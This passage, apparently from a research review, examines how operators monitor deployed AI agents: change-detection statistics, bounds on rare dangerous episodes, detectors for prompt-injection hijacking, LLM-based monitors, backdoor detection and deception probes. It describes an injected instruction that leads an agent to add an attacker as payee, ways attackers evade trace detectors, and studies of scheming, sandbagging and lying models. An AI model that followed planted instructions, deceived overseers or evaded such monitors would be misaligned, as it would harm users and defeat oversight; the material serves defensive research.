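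Suppose a deployment normally averages 2 denied calls per run, and the operator wants to know if the average rises to 3. After each run, the monitor compares the probability of the observed count x under an average of 3 with its probability under an average of 2. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent events at a steady rate), the natural logarithm of the ratio is x ln(3/2) − (3 − 2), or 0.405x − 1. The monitor adds this number to its score, which never falls below zero:

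S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + 0.405x_t − 1)

The monitor raises an alarm when its score, S_t, reaches a threshold. A run with 2 denied calls changes the score by −0.19, a run with 3 by +0.22 and a run with 5 by +1.03. While runs average 2 denied calls, the score drifts down and stays near zero. Once they average 3, it climbs by about 0.216 per run.

The floor at zero prevents a quiet period from delaying a later alarm. Without it, the score would fall to about −19 after 100 normal runs. If denied calls then rose to 3, the score would take almost 90 runs just to return to zero.

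| Threshold | Average runs between false alarms | Average delay after the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | At least about 100 | About 21 runs |
| 9.2 | At least about 10,000 | About 43 runs |

Doubling the threshold doubles the delay, but it makes the minimum interval between false alarms a hundred times longer. This follows from two formulas in *Sequential change-point detection* (2022). For a threshold b, the average time between false alarms grows in proportion to e^b. The delay is roughly b/D, where D is the average amount that each observation adds to the score after the change, here 0.216. (The middle column gives guaranteed minimums, and the true averages in this example are several times longer.)

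When false alarms must be rare, no other method with the same interval between false alarms has a much shorter worst-case detection delay than CUSUM. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains his 1971 proof of this result. The proof assumes that the operator knows what the data look like before and after the change.

How long the monitor must watch therefore depends mostly on how much evidence each observation provides. If denied calls jumped from 2 to 6, a CUSUM designed for that jump would need about two runs to detect it at the lower threshold. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the method to the tokens of a model's answer. It estimates that each token after a hallucination starts adds about 3.5 to the score, sixteen times as much as each run adds in the earlier denied-calls example. The theoretical minimum delay is therefore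 one or two tokens.

A delay of 21 runs may be fine for catching a slow change in an agent's behaviour, but it is too long if the agent can do serious harm in one run. CUSUM also relies on the assumed distribution. Real counts often vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, and one harmless run with 22 denied calls would add 7.9 to the score, enough by itself to cross the lower threshold. Capping what one run can add would help, but it would also slow the response to real jumps.

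CUSUM counts observations rather than hours, which makes it easier to use across deployments. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) warns about the more common moving averages that reduce the weight of old data according to elapsed time. The time between an agent's actions can differ by orders of magnitude across deployments, so an average that halves the weight of old data every hour might cover thousands of actions by a fast agent but only one or two by a slow one.

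### What a wrong baseline does

Now suppose the baseline of 2 came from other deployments, and this one had averaged 3 denied calls all along. The deployment's behaviour hasn't changed, but the score climbs by 0.216 per run from the start. At a threshold of 4.6, the monitor raises a false alarm about every 21 runs, resetting the score to zero each time. That makes about 47 false alarms in 1,000 runs.

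Raising the threshold doesn't make up for a wrong baseline, because the monitor then takes much longer to detect a real rise. At a threshold of 9.2, false alarms come every 43 runs, when the operator expected at least 10,000 runs between them. To get that interval with the wrong baseline, the operator would need a threshold of about 2,160. The monitor would then take about 2,600 runs to detect a real rise from 3 to 4.5 denied calls. With the baseline correctly set at 3, a CUSUM designed for that rise would detect it in about 14 runs at a threshold of 4.6.

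The monitor can also miss a real increase. Its score tends to rise only when the average is above about 2.47 denied calls per run. The bank assistant's average could therefore rise from its usual 0.1 to 2, a twentyfold increase, and the monitor would treat this as normal.

This is the best argument so far for a per-deployment baseline, although the monitor needs only one correct number from the deployment. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) develops a similar alarm for deployed agents, covering events that either happen or don't in each episode. The evaluator registers a reference rate in advance. The limit on false alarms then holds even if episodes influence each other, provided the rate of harmless events never exceeds the reference. An operator who is unsure of that rate can set the reference high to prevent unnecessary alarms,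 but an attacker who stays below the reference may then never trigger one.

Estimating normal behaviour accurately enough takes a moderate amount of history. In the denied-calls example, the estimate has to be within about 0.47 calls per run, or the score may climb even though behaviour hasn't changed. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, about 35 runs give this accuracy with 95% confidence. If their variance is ten times as large, as in the earlier example of partial pooling, the operator needs about 350 runs.

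Collecting more history doesn't help if the behaviour is already changing during that time. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a decline that starts with the first turn of a conversation, so there is no stable period for a baseline. The researchers also ran a version without this decline, in which the only changes were scheduled ones. They developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini. Without adjustment, it detected 6 of 18 changes on Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 on Gemma 3 12B.

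The baseline period may be part of the explanation. The monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40 because it was still filling its window and collecting reference values, but the first scheduled change came at turn 34. A simpler threshold rule on a different measure detected 11 and 16 of the 18 changes, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without a change.

### When nothing has happened yet

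Denied calls are common enough for an operator to estimate their normal rate within weeks, but dangerous episodes are so rare that an operator may see none for a long time. OpenAI, for example, reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access to its long-running model.

A record with no dangerous episodes is more reassuring when it covers more runs. If a fraction p of runs contain a dangerous episode, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So if an operator has seen no episodes in n runs, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

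| Runs without an episode | 95% upper bound on the rate | Time needed at 50 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | Less than a day |
| 300 | 1% | 6 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 20 months |

OpenAI doesn't say how many runs its several weeks covered. If there were 300, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. In the running example, where 0.5% of runs are dangerous, the company would have a 22% chance of seeing no episodes in its first 300 runs.

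The rule also assumes that the monitor catches every episode. If it catches only 80% of them, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. A monitor that catches none would produce the same clean record as one watching a perfectly safe agent, so the operator has to measure recall in some other way. Runs that share a cause are also weaker evidence than the same number of independent runs, so a thousand runs of the same easy task are much weaker evidence than runs of a thousand different tasks.

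A long record without harmful answers doesn't rule out harm at a larger scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers a million queries a day, where each answer has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful. The model will produce one harmful answer a day on average. By the rule of three, an operator would need three million harmless answers in a row to rule out a rate that low.

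### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Waiting for episodes wastes much of the information in a run. If an agent behaves well, the operator records a zero, whether misbehaviour was almost impossible or had a one in ten chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) recover some of this information by estimating the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. They can ask the same question many times and count how often the behaviour occurs or, for a specific answer, calculate its probability directly from the model.

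Most of the risk tends to come from a few queries that are unusually likely to produce the dangerous behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities often grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. They convert each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

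Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% probability of producing a bad answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% probability. If the trend is a straight line, each tenfold increase in queries raises the score by the same amount, which gives a forecast of about 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and about 13% for the worst in 100,000. An operator with 1,000 queries could therefore forecast this rise before observing any bad answers.

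The researchers tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is an improvement on the rule of three, which gives no estimate for the worst query.

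Another of their experiments is closer to the company's problem. They generated 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions that give a model its role) for assistants in fields such as sales, business and medicine. They then measured how likely each assistant was to choose the power-seeking or otherwise misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. Each system prompt is a bit like a separate deployment, so the method forecasts how bad the worst deployment will be.

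On average, these forecasts missed the true probability by 5 percentage points. When no assistant in the sample had yet preferred a misaligned answer, which is when an operator most needs a forecast, the average error was 14 points. The forecasts also don't identify which deployment will be worst, so they can't replace monitoring each one. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect how it behaves on open-ended tasks.

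Estimating a small probability directly takes many samples. Angell and colleagues therefore make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its activations, and sample from that instead. To correct for the difference, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each was a thousand times more likely under that version than under the original. The estimate for the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

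In their tests, this method matched ordinary repeated sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights and relies on another language model to detect harm. So far, the researchers have applied it only to single answers from models that don't write out their reasoning.

Both methods assume that the test queries resemble those the model will receive in deployment. Jones and colleagues state this condition explicitly but don't test what happens when it fails. They point out that attackers adapt and that users apply models in new settings.

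The condition is probably hard to meet. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, the probability of a harmful answer sometimes changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request, it rose from an estimated zero to 14% on Qwen2.5-7B. Their forecast for unseen queries worked well, but those queries were rewordings of the same 309 requests, split at random, so nearly every one probably had a close variant in the test set. Forecasting them is much easier than using the coding agent's tasks to forecast the bank assistant's behaviour.

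Neither method has a published test on long agent runs. Repeating a day-long run a thousand times would be very expensive, and the operator would have to reset the environment exactly each time. In OpenAI's replay, the model doesn't misbehave in the same way every time, which OpenAI treats as a limitation. OpenAI could make better use of the method by repeating each replay a hundred times and measuring how often the model misbehaves on that task and how often the monitor detects it.

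### New model versions

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Signals in the Noise* that drift and the gradual accumulation of resources are visible only over time, so one-off tests and periodic audits will miss them. They want operators to set a baseline at deployment and then track deviations more or less continuously. Their argument draws on published work and 14 expert interviews, but they have not tested it. They acknowledge that such monitoring takes a lot of resources.

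The system may change before the monitor has watched it for long enough. Suppose the coding agent completes 50 runs a day and receives a new model version every week. Each version then completes 350 runs, which is just about enough for a baseline of denied calls, even if the counts vary a lot. But after a week without a dangerous episode, the upper bound on the rate of such episodes is still almost 0.9%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take two months, by which time the company would have replaced the model eight times.

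The operator could also count runs of earlier versions, but this assumes that the new version behaves like the old ones, which is what the operator wants to find out. The operator could compromise by giving old runs less weight. If 7,000 runs of earlier versions count for a tenth each, they add the equivalent of 700 runs to the 350 from the new version, and the bound falls from 0.9% to 0.3%. However, this lower bound depends on the weight of a tenth, which is a guess.

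An update can also damage the detector. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues simulated small shifts in the internal representations that a safety classifier reads. A shift of about one degree reduced AUROC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The classifier was still highly confident in 72% of its errors, so an operator can't conclude from normal-looking scores that a detector still works. The shifts were artificial, so the results don't show how often real model updates do this much damage.

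Frequent restarts also make false alarms harder to control. *What Changed?* (2026) notes that its change detector's guarantee applies only until the next reset, so the operator has to divide the allowance for false alarms among the periods between resets. If each of 52 weekly versions has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, each version can have only about a 0.1% chance. In tests of this kind, the evidence needed for an alarm grows with the logarithm of one over the permitted chance, so the monitor would need about 2.3 times as much evidence for each alarm as it would at 5% per version.

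Some of this conflict disappears if the operator counts runs instead of days. A large developer may complete 3,000 runs in an hour. A smaller company could get hundreds or thousands of runs in a day by keeping a library of past tasks and running each new version on all of them before release. The results would depend on how well the library matches current work and on whether the model behaves the same in a replay as in real use. Some behaviour depends on the calendar. If the bank assistant handles unusual requests at the end of each month, a thousand runs from the first week will not include them.

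## Why detectors trained on agent traces fail in new deployments

A detector trained on labelled traces from the company's coding agent may fail on its bank assistant, so the company may still need to watch each deployment for weeks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained five detectors on one collection of traces, then tested them on new tasks, new tools and finally a different collection. The detectors did slightly worse on new tasks and much worse with new tools. On the different collection they were no better than guessing, although a language-model monitor with no training on either collection still did well.

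### Hijacked agents and two datasets

An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's request. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Nobody hijacked the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face, so these results are only indirect evidence about agents that go wrong on their own. The detectors also read only finished runs, so they can't warn of a hijacking.

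The training traces come from *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), which presents a dataset of 12,536 synthetic traces covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. A Llama model wrote each trace in full, including the results of the tool calls. In one trace, a user asks to apply for a loan and check the fees. The fee lookup returns the fees along with a made-up policy instructing the agent to send sensitive information to an outside address, and the agent adds that address to the account as a payee. An attack succeeds in 5,536 traces. In the others, the agent does ordinary work (4,000), notices a planted instruction and refuses it (1,500), or handles a legitimate request that looks suspicious, such as forwarding a document to the company's own audit address (1,500).

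The second dataset comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which Microsoft's researchers tested their written baselines. Abbasi and colleagues used 392 harmless runs and 2,294 in which the attack succeeded, recorded from five language models. They set aside 4,987 in which the attack failed. In these runs, agents called working tools in a simulated environment, so no single model wrote the whole trace.

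The table describes the detectors and gives their AUROC on AgentDrift when the test runs resemble the training runs.

| Detector | What it reads | AUROC on AgentDrift |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Ten measures, such as the number of steps and the length of tool results, but no tool names | 0.830 |
| Tools and behaviour | The same ten measures, plus how often the agent called each tool | 0.879 |
| Sequence | The same ten measures, plus the order of the tool calls | 0.936 |
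| Step embedding | Each step's full text, converted to numbers by a general-purpose language encoder | 0.998 |
| Word | How often each word and word pair occurs in the full text | 0.999 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 70B (not trained on traces) | The user's request, tool names and inputs, but no tool results | 0.856 |

The step-embedding detector follows the design of *DriftNet* (2026), which AgentDrift's creators built, then trained and tested only on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt it because its code isn't public. AlignmentCheck, which Microsoft's researchers used for comparison, prompts a language model at each step to judge whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal the user did not set.

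### New tasks and new tools

New tasks made almost no difference on AgentDrift. On tasks missing from the training data, the tools-and-behaviour detector's AUROC rose by 0.023 and the sequence detector's fell by 0.020, and neither change was distinguishable from chance. New fictional users and employers made no detectable difference either.

Zavrak (2026) seems to disagree in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*. One detector in that study reads only the tool's name, a numerical code for the inputs and the length of the result. Its AUROC was 0.898 when the training and test runs shared tasks, but 0.640 when they did not. This is probably because different tasks in Zavrak's data use different tools, so a detector can learn which tools go with which tasks instead of what an attack looks like. In AgentDrift, all the tasks in a field share one set of tools, so a new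 task brings no new tools.

Detectors that read the content of the tool calls declined less in Zavrak's test, from 0.992 to 0.891. Even the lower score may overstate how well they detect attacks. All the attacks in that dataset target a single model, whereas the harmless runs come from eight, so the detectors may partly be recognising one model's writing style.

To study the tools separately, Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the new runs that go to tools seen in training. If the bank assistant makes 1,000 calls and 150 go to tools that the coding agent also uses, coverage is 15%. An operator can calculate this before using a detector and without labelled runs.

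The researchers then hid a random share of the tool names in the AgentDrift test runs. This lowers coverage but changes nothing else. In a harder test, they trained the detectors on four of the five fields and tested them on the fifth. AgentDrift's fields have no tools in common, so coverage was again zero.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, all tool names hidden | AUROC on a left-out field (range over five) |
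|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.830 | 0.830 | 0.792 to 0.896 |
| Tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 | 0.739 to 0.862 |
| Sequence | 0.936 | 0.674 | 0.639 to 0.736 |
| Sequence, trained with some tool names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 | 0.747 to 0.870 |

The ranking of the first three detectors reverses as coverage falls, with the order changing between 78% and 48%. At 48%, the tools-and-behaviour detector scores 0.825, about level with the behaviour detector, and the sequence detector has fallen below both. A company that chose the detector with the best score on its coding agent would therefore choose the worst of the three for a deployment whose tools are mostly new.

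The reversal may be less common in practice than these figures suggest, because two real deployments will usually share some tools. When Abbasi and colleagues instead left out one of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, the tools-and-behaviour detector did not consistently perform worse than the behaviour detector.

### Why unfamiliar tools do so much damage

The sequence detector represents each tool by 32 numbers, which training adjusts. All unfamiliar tools share one extra set of 32 numbers. No training run contains an unfamiliar tool, so training never adjusts this set, and the detector's response to it is more or less arbitrary. On harmless runs from a field left out of training, the tool part of the detector added about 6.5 more to the log-odds score than it did on harmless training runs, which multiplies the estimated odds of an attack by nearly 700.

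The tools-and-behaviour detector, which adds up weighted evidence from the tool counts and ten behavioural measures, fails in a different way. If every tool is unfamiliar, all the tool counts are zero, so the tool part adds the same constant to every run. This causes more false alarms at a fixed threshold but doesn't change the ranking, which then depends only on the behavioural weights. Training fitted those weights to work alongside the tool counts, so without the counts they rank runs worse than weights fitted to behaviour alone.

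The remedy is to include unfamiliar tools in the training. Abbasi and colleagues retrained the sequence detector using dropout, replacing the tool in each call with the "unfamiliar" marker with a probability of 20%. This raised the AUROC from 0.674 to 0.794 when none of the tools were known, and did not reduce performance when they were. Like the cold start described earlier, the problem comes from missing data, but here the developer can fix part of it before deployment.

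Dropout only partly fixes the problem. In all five left-out fields, the retrained sequence detector still scored below the behaviour detector, which doesn't use tool information. Dropout trains a detector to work without tool names, but it provides no information about what the new tools do. If most of a deployment's tools are new, the operator might as well use the simpler behaviour detector.

### A new dataset

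The largest change was from AgentDrift to AgentDojo. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage is 7.5%. The right-hand column gives results for detectors of the same design trained on AgentDojo itself and tested on different user tasks.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDrift | AUROC on AgentDojo, trained on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 0.482 | 0.741 |
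| Tools and behaviour | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence | 0.513 | 0.840 |
| Step embedding | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word | 0.520 | 0.996 |

Every detector trained on AgentDrift scored close to 0.5, which is chance level. At the threshold set in training, the tools-and-behaviour detector flagged 22.4% of the harmless runs and 22.5% of the hijacked ones, so an alarm indicated almost nothing about whether a run had been hijacked. Resetting the threshold wouldn't help, because the detector's scores don't usefully rank hijacked runs above harmless ones.

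New tools can't fully explain the failure, because the behaviour detector ignores tool names and still scored 0.482. The mix of models isn't the cause either. One version of GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked runs, but when Abbasi and colleagues reweighted the runs to correct for this, the tools-and-behaviour detector scored 0.486.

The right-hand column shows that hijackings in AgentDojo are detectable, but this is weak evidence that the company could detect them in a new deployment. Those detectors were trained on about 1,800 labelled hijackings from the target environment, which a new deployment won't have. They were also tested on attacks whose goals had often appeared in training. When the researchers tested on attackers' goals that were missing from training, the behaviour, tools-and-behaviour and sequence detectors scored only 0.645 to 0.719.

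Zavrak's results give a rough idea of how many labelled runs local training needs. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.800 on new tasks with a tenth of the labels (roughly 350 sessions, by my calculation), 0.929 with half, and 0.944 with all of them.

Many developers would not notice a failure like this. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven published evaluations of trace detectors. Six report no test on data from a second source, and the other five report only a limited one. TraceAegis, which scored well on its hospital and procurement agents, is one of the six.

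### Cues left by the way the data were made

In AgentDrift, as in the first drafts of *PreAct-Bench*, a detector can tell harmless runs from hijacked ones by the generator's wording. The word detector's strongest sign of a harmless run is the number "2026", which occurs in 74% of the ordinary runs and 85% of the refused attacks, but in only 5% of the hijacked runs. The year has nothing to do with hijacking. The wording differs because the Llama model followed a separate set of instructions for each category.

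Pinjari and Saint-Germain found several such habits themselves. About 29% of the planted instructions contain the same invented internet domain, and 75% of the harmless but suspicious-looking traces mention $5,000. They also found that each parallel generation job had produced its own fictional users, so in four of the five fields most users appear in only one category. A lookup table that matched each test trace to its user in the training data classified 86.1% of traces correctly, compared with 55.8% for always answering "not hijacked".

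Removing one cue doesn't help much if others remain. When Abbasi and colleagues masked the names or deleted all the digits, the word detector's AUROC changed by at most 0.001. The detector reaches 0.999 while ignoring the sequence of steps almost entirely, which undermines Pinjari and Saint-Germain's conclusion that nobody could solve the AgentDrift dataset without modelling that sequence. They based this conclusion on a deliberately crude detector that used six surface features and caught only 55.4% of attacks.

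AgentDojo has a different shortcut. Five fixed attack phrases occur in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the harmless ones, so a rule that searches for them separates the two with an AUROC of 0.998. But they also occur in 94.7% of the failed attacks, so the rule detects hijacking attempts and barely distinguishes those that worked from those that failed.

Even the behaviour detector relied on a cue of this kind. Tool results in AgentDrift's hijacked runs tend to be short, including at steps where nothing is wrong. Removing the detector's two measures of result length lowered its AUROC by 0.11 to 0.22 in each left-out field. In AgentDojo the relationship is slightly reversed, which helps to explain why the detector failed there. Attackers can also manipulate the cue, because they write part of the result. Adding 1,200 characters to each planted instruction reduced the share of hijackings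 caught by the tools-and-behaviour detector from 77% to 3%. The researchers did not test whether agents would still obey the longer instructions.

These cues also explain why the step-embedding detector scored at least 0.904 and the word detector at least 0.980 on AgentDrift's left-out fields, while both were near chance on AgentDojo. The left-out fields had new tools and subject matter, but the same Llama model had written every AgentDrift trace. If the company had one model write practice traces for all three of its roles, it could easily mistake similar success for transfer.

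*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) reports the same problem in classifiers that read single prompts instead of agent traces. The classifiers learned from 18 public datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Their AUROC was 0.996 on new prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Another classifier identified a prompt's dataset 96.6% of the time. Most of the datasets contain only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so knowing the dataset often reveals whether the prompt is malicious. Accuracy also dropped on datasets that contain both, so this doesn't fully explain the problem.

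Fomin tried seven standard remedies, such as reweighting the training samples, and none closed the gap. Removing 14 features that looked like shortcuts barely changed the AUROC, because other features carried the same information. The drop is much smaller than the one from AgentDrift to AgentDojo, but a new prompt dataset changes fewer things than a new dataset of agents, tools and attacks.

### What counts as an attack

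The two datasets also define hijacking differently. In AgentDrift, a trace counts as hijacked if even one step serves the attacker, and in 1,500 of the 5,536 hijacked traces the agent recovers and returns to the user's task. In AgentDojo, a run counts as hijacked only if the agent achieves the attacker's goal. An agent that starts to follow a planted instruction and then stops would therefore be a positive example in AgentDrift but a failed attack in AgentDojo.

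Some AgentDojo attacks aim only to stop the agent from finishing its work. The benchmark counts these as successful whenever the user's task is incomplete, whatever the reason. Such runs make up 101 of the 2,294, too few to explain the failed transfer.

The choice of harmless runs matters more. When Abbasi and colleagues added the 4,987 failed attacks to AgentDojo's harmless runs, the AUROC of the detectors trained on AgentDrift rose to between 0.572 and 0.645. The detectors had not changed, but they gave failed attacks lower scores than ordinary runs, so counting failed attacks as harmless made the ranking look better.

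Nobody has measured how much each difference between datasets contributes to these failures. AgentDrift and AgentDojo differ in their tools, tasks, attacks, labels and how their traces were produced. Separating the effects of these differences would require pairs of datasets that differ in only one respect.

### A monitor that did transfer

AlignmentCheck was not trained on either dataset, yet its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 70B and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, more than 0.4 higher than that of any detector trained on AgentDrift. Hijackings in the two datasets must therefore share something a monitor can detect, and the failure to transfer is a fault of the trained detectors rather than the task.

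The most likely reason is that AlignmentCheck compares each action with the user's request. It never reads the tool results, so neither attack phrases nor the length of the results can influence it directly. Unfamiliar tools are also less of a problem, because a language model can usually guess what a tool called "transfer money" does. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, AlignmentCheck's AUROC on AgentDrift fell from 0.856 to 0.765. A company whose internal tools have cryptic names would probably see a similar drop.

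A language model's verdicts also seem to depend on what it is asked to judge. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the Llama model that wrote AgentDrift's traces review the finished traces, including tool results, against a checklist. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless but suspicious-looking traces, mostly because their content looked suspicious. AlignmentCheck, running on a model from the same family, flagged only 22% of AgentDrift's harmless test runs, even though more than a quarter of all the harmless test runs looked suspicious.

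The AgentDojo result may be too favourable, because Meta, which developed AlignmentCheck, had already evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it for that benchmark. AgentDrift avoids this problem because it appeared more than a year after the prompt, but a Llama model wrote its traces, which may make them easier for Llama to judge. Neither concern applies to Claude on AgentDrift, so its AUROC of 0.817 is probably the fairest single estimate of how AlignmentCheck would perform in a new deployment. That is well above chance but below the 0.930. With Llama, most alarms from the monitor's standard rule would be false if hijackings were rare.

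*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) independently supports the idea that language-model monitors transfer. It tested monitors meant to detect agents that secretly pursue a harmful goal while appearing to do their assigned task. The monitors' prompts were chosen from several candidates using 2,000 synthetic traces, and the monitors still picked up a meaningful signal on 7,500 runs in five more realistic environments, including AgentDojo. Heavier automatic tuning on the synthetic traces gave no further improvement and led to overfitting, which fits what happened to the detectors trained on AgentDrift.

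Storf and colleagues gave the agents harmful goals and kept only the runs in which the agent achieved them, discarding about half. The test therefore excluded failed or half-hearted attempts, which a real monitor would also have to judge, and was easier than real use in that respect.

### A new model behind the agent

A company that deploys an agent will change the model behind it more often than it changes the agent's job. Sanna (2025), in *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, tested whether detectors trained on one model work on others, using 1,198 traces from six models. Half the traces contain a simulated backdoor, a hidden harmful behaviour that certain words or files set off. Sanna trained a separate detector for each model on 51 measures of timing, tool use and data flow. The detectors averaged 92.7% accuracy on traces from the model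 each was trained on and 49.2% on traces from the other models, where guessing would give 50%.

Timing seems to be a large part of the problem, since half the timing measures varied widely from model to model. Sanna acknowledges that each model ran on its provider's own hardware, so a detector may have learned the speed of the servers rather than anything about the model. A company that hosts all its models on the same machines might see a smaller drop in performance.

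An accuracy of 49.2% may also reflect a misplaced threshold rather than a lost signal. If a new model takes twice as long over every step, a detector that treats slowness as suspicious might flag every trace, for an accuracy of 50%, while still giving the backdoored traces the highest scores. The cross-model AUROC would show which explanation is correct, but the published comparison uses accuracy.

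Training one detector on traces from all six models raised accuracy to 89.8%, and adding the model's identity as an input raised it to 90.6%. This is encouraging for a company that can collect labelled traces from every model it uses. It doesn't show that a pooled detector would work on a new model, because the training data included traces from all six. Researchers could test this with Sanna's traces by leaving each model out of the training data in turn and testing the detector on it.

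## Why probes of a model's internal activations transfer unevenly

An activation probe may avoid some of the failures of trace detectors. The company's coding agent and bank assistant run on the same model, so a probe fitted on one can at least be run on the other, even if they share no tools. But the probe can still fail when the wording or topic changes, when prompts become much longer, or when the developer replaces the model. These failures have different causes, and some are much easier to repair than others.

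### How a linear probe works

The simplest probe, as described earlier, converts a weighted sum of activations into a score. It reads one layer of the model, which in Llama-3.1-8B produces 4,096 numbers for each token. Its formula is

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, w·x is the weighted sum, b is an offset, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

To train the probe, the developer runs labelled texts through the model and records the activations. An optimiser then adjusts w and b to minimise the average loss, which is −ln p for a harmful text and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. The developer also chooses which layer to read, and whether to use only the last token's activations or the average over all tokens.

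Suppose a layer had only two activations, and training gave the probe weights of 2 and −1 and an offset of −1. A harmful prompt with activations 1.5 and 0.5 gets a sum of 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, for a score of 0.82. Now suppose a second model computes the same two numbers but stores them in the opposite order. The probe applies each weight to the wrong number, so the sum becomes 1 − 1.5 − 1 = −1.5 and the score falls to 0.18.

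Training starts from random numbers, so nothing makes activation 731 in one model correspond to activation 731 in another, and many models have different numbers of activations. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B match in both width and number of layers, so a probe trained on one will run on the other. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.480 for probes transferred this way on trivia tasks, compared with 0.966 for probes used on the model they were trained on.

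The developer can either train a new probe on the second model or translate between the two sets of coordinates. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes a translation that needs no labels. The developer runs the same neutral text through both models and uses regression to find a matrix M and an offset c that predict model A's activations from model B's, so that x_A ≈ M x_B + c. Substituting this into A's probe gives

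w·x_A + b ≈ (Mᵀw)·x_B + (w·c + b)

The right-hand side is a linear probe for model B, with weights Mᵀw.

### New wording and new kinds of deception

Deception is the best-studied case. In early 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.999 for a deception probe on Llama-3.3-70B. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites that result and shows how easily such a probe can fail.

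Kumar tested Google's Gemma 3 models in four sizes, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. Probes trained on these answers reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new questions. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight other styles, such as those of a pirate, a child or a robot. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4B model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, on the 27B model. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the surface differences the probes had learned.

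The proposed fix was to add four of the styles to the training data. On the four styles left out, the new probes averaged 0.979 on the 4B model and 0.983 on the 27B model. Kumar concludes that the collapse came entirely from narrow training data, but the 27B comparison doesn't support that, because the new probe read layer 34 and the one that collapsed read layer 27. At layer 34, a probe trained only on the plain style averaged 0.921 on the same four styles. Most of the recovery therefore seems to have come from changing layers, with the added styles contributing the remaining 0.062.

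A small set of varied examples would be useful even if the developer used it only to choose the layer. Both layers gave near-perfect scores on plain text, so plain text could not have shown which layer was better.

Changing the kind of deception hurt the probes' performance in a way that was harder to reverse. Kumar also had data on deceptive role-play and on answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. On the 27B model, the probe trained on instructed lies scored 0.460 on role-play and 0.147 on contradicted beliefs. A score of 0.147 is worse than chance, because the probe usually ranks the honest answer as the more deceptive one. Retraining each probe at the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception didn't help on average.

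Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that Llama-3.1-8B represents new kinds of deception in a form that a linear probe can read, so a lack of such a representation doesn't explain the uneven transfer they observed. They trained a probe on role-play deception and tested it on three other datasets. In two of them, an agent lies about insider trading, in a report or when asked to confirm it. In the third, a model deliberately underperforms (sandbagging).

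They first reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the role-play data vary most. Probes trained on the new datasets scored between 0.87 and 0.95 using only these components, so the components retained the information the probes needed. They then searched for the 7 to 15 components that worked best on each new dataset, but still learned the weights from the role-play data alone.

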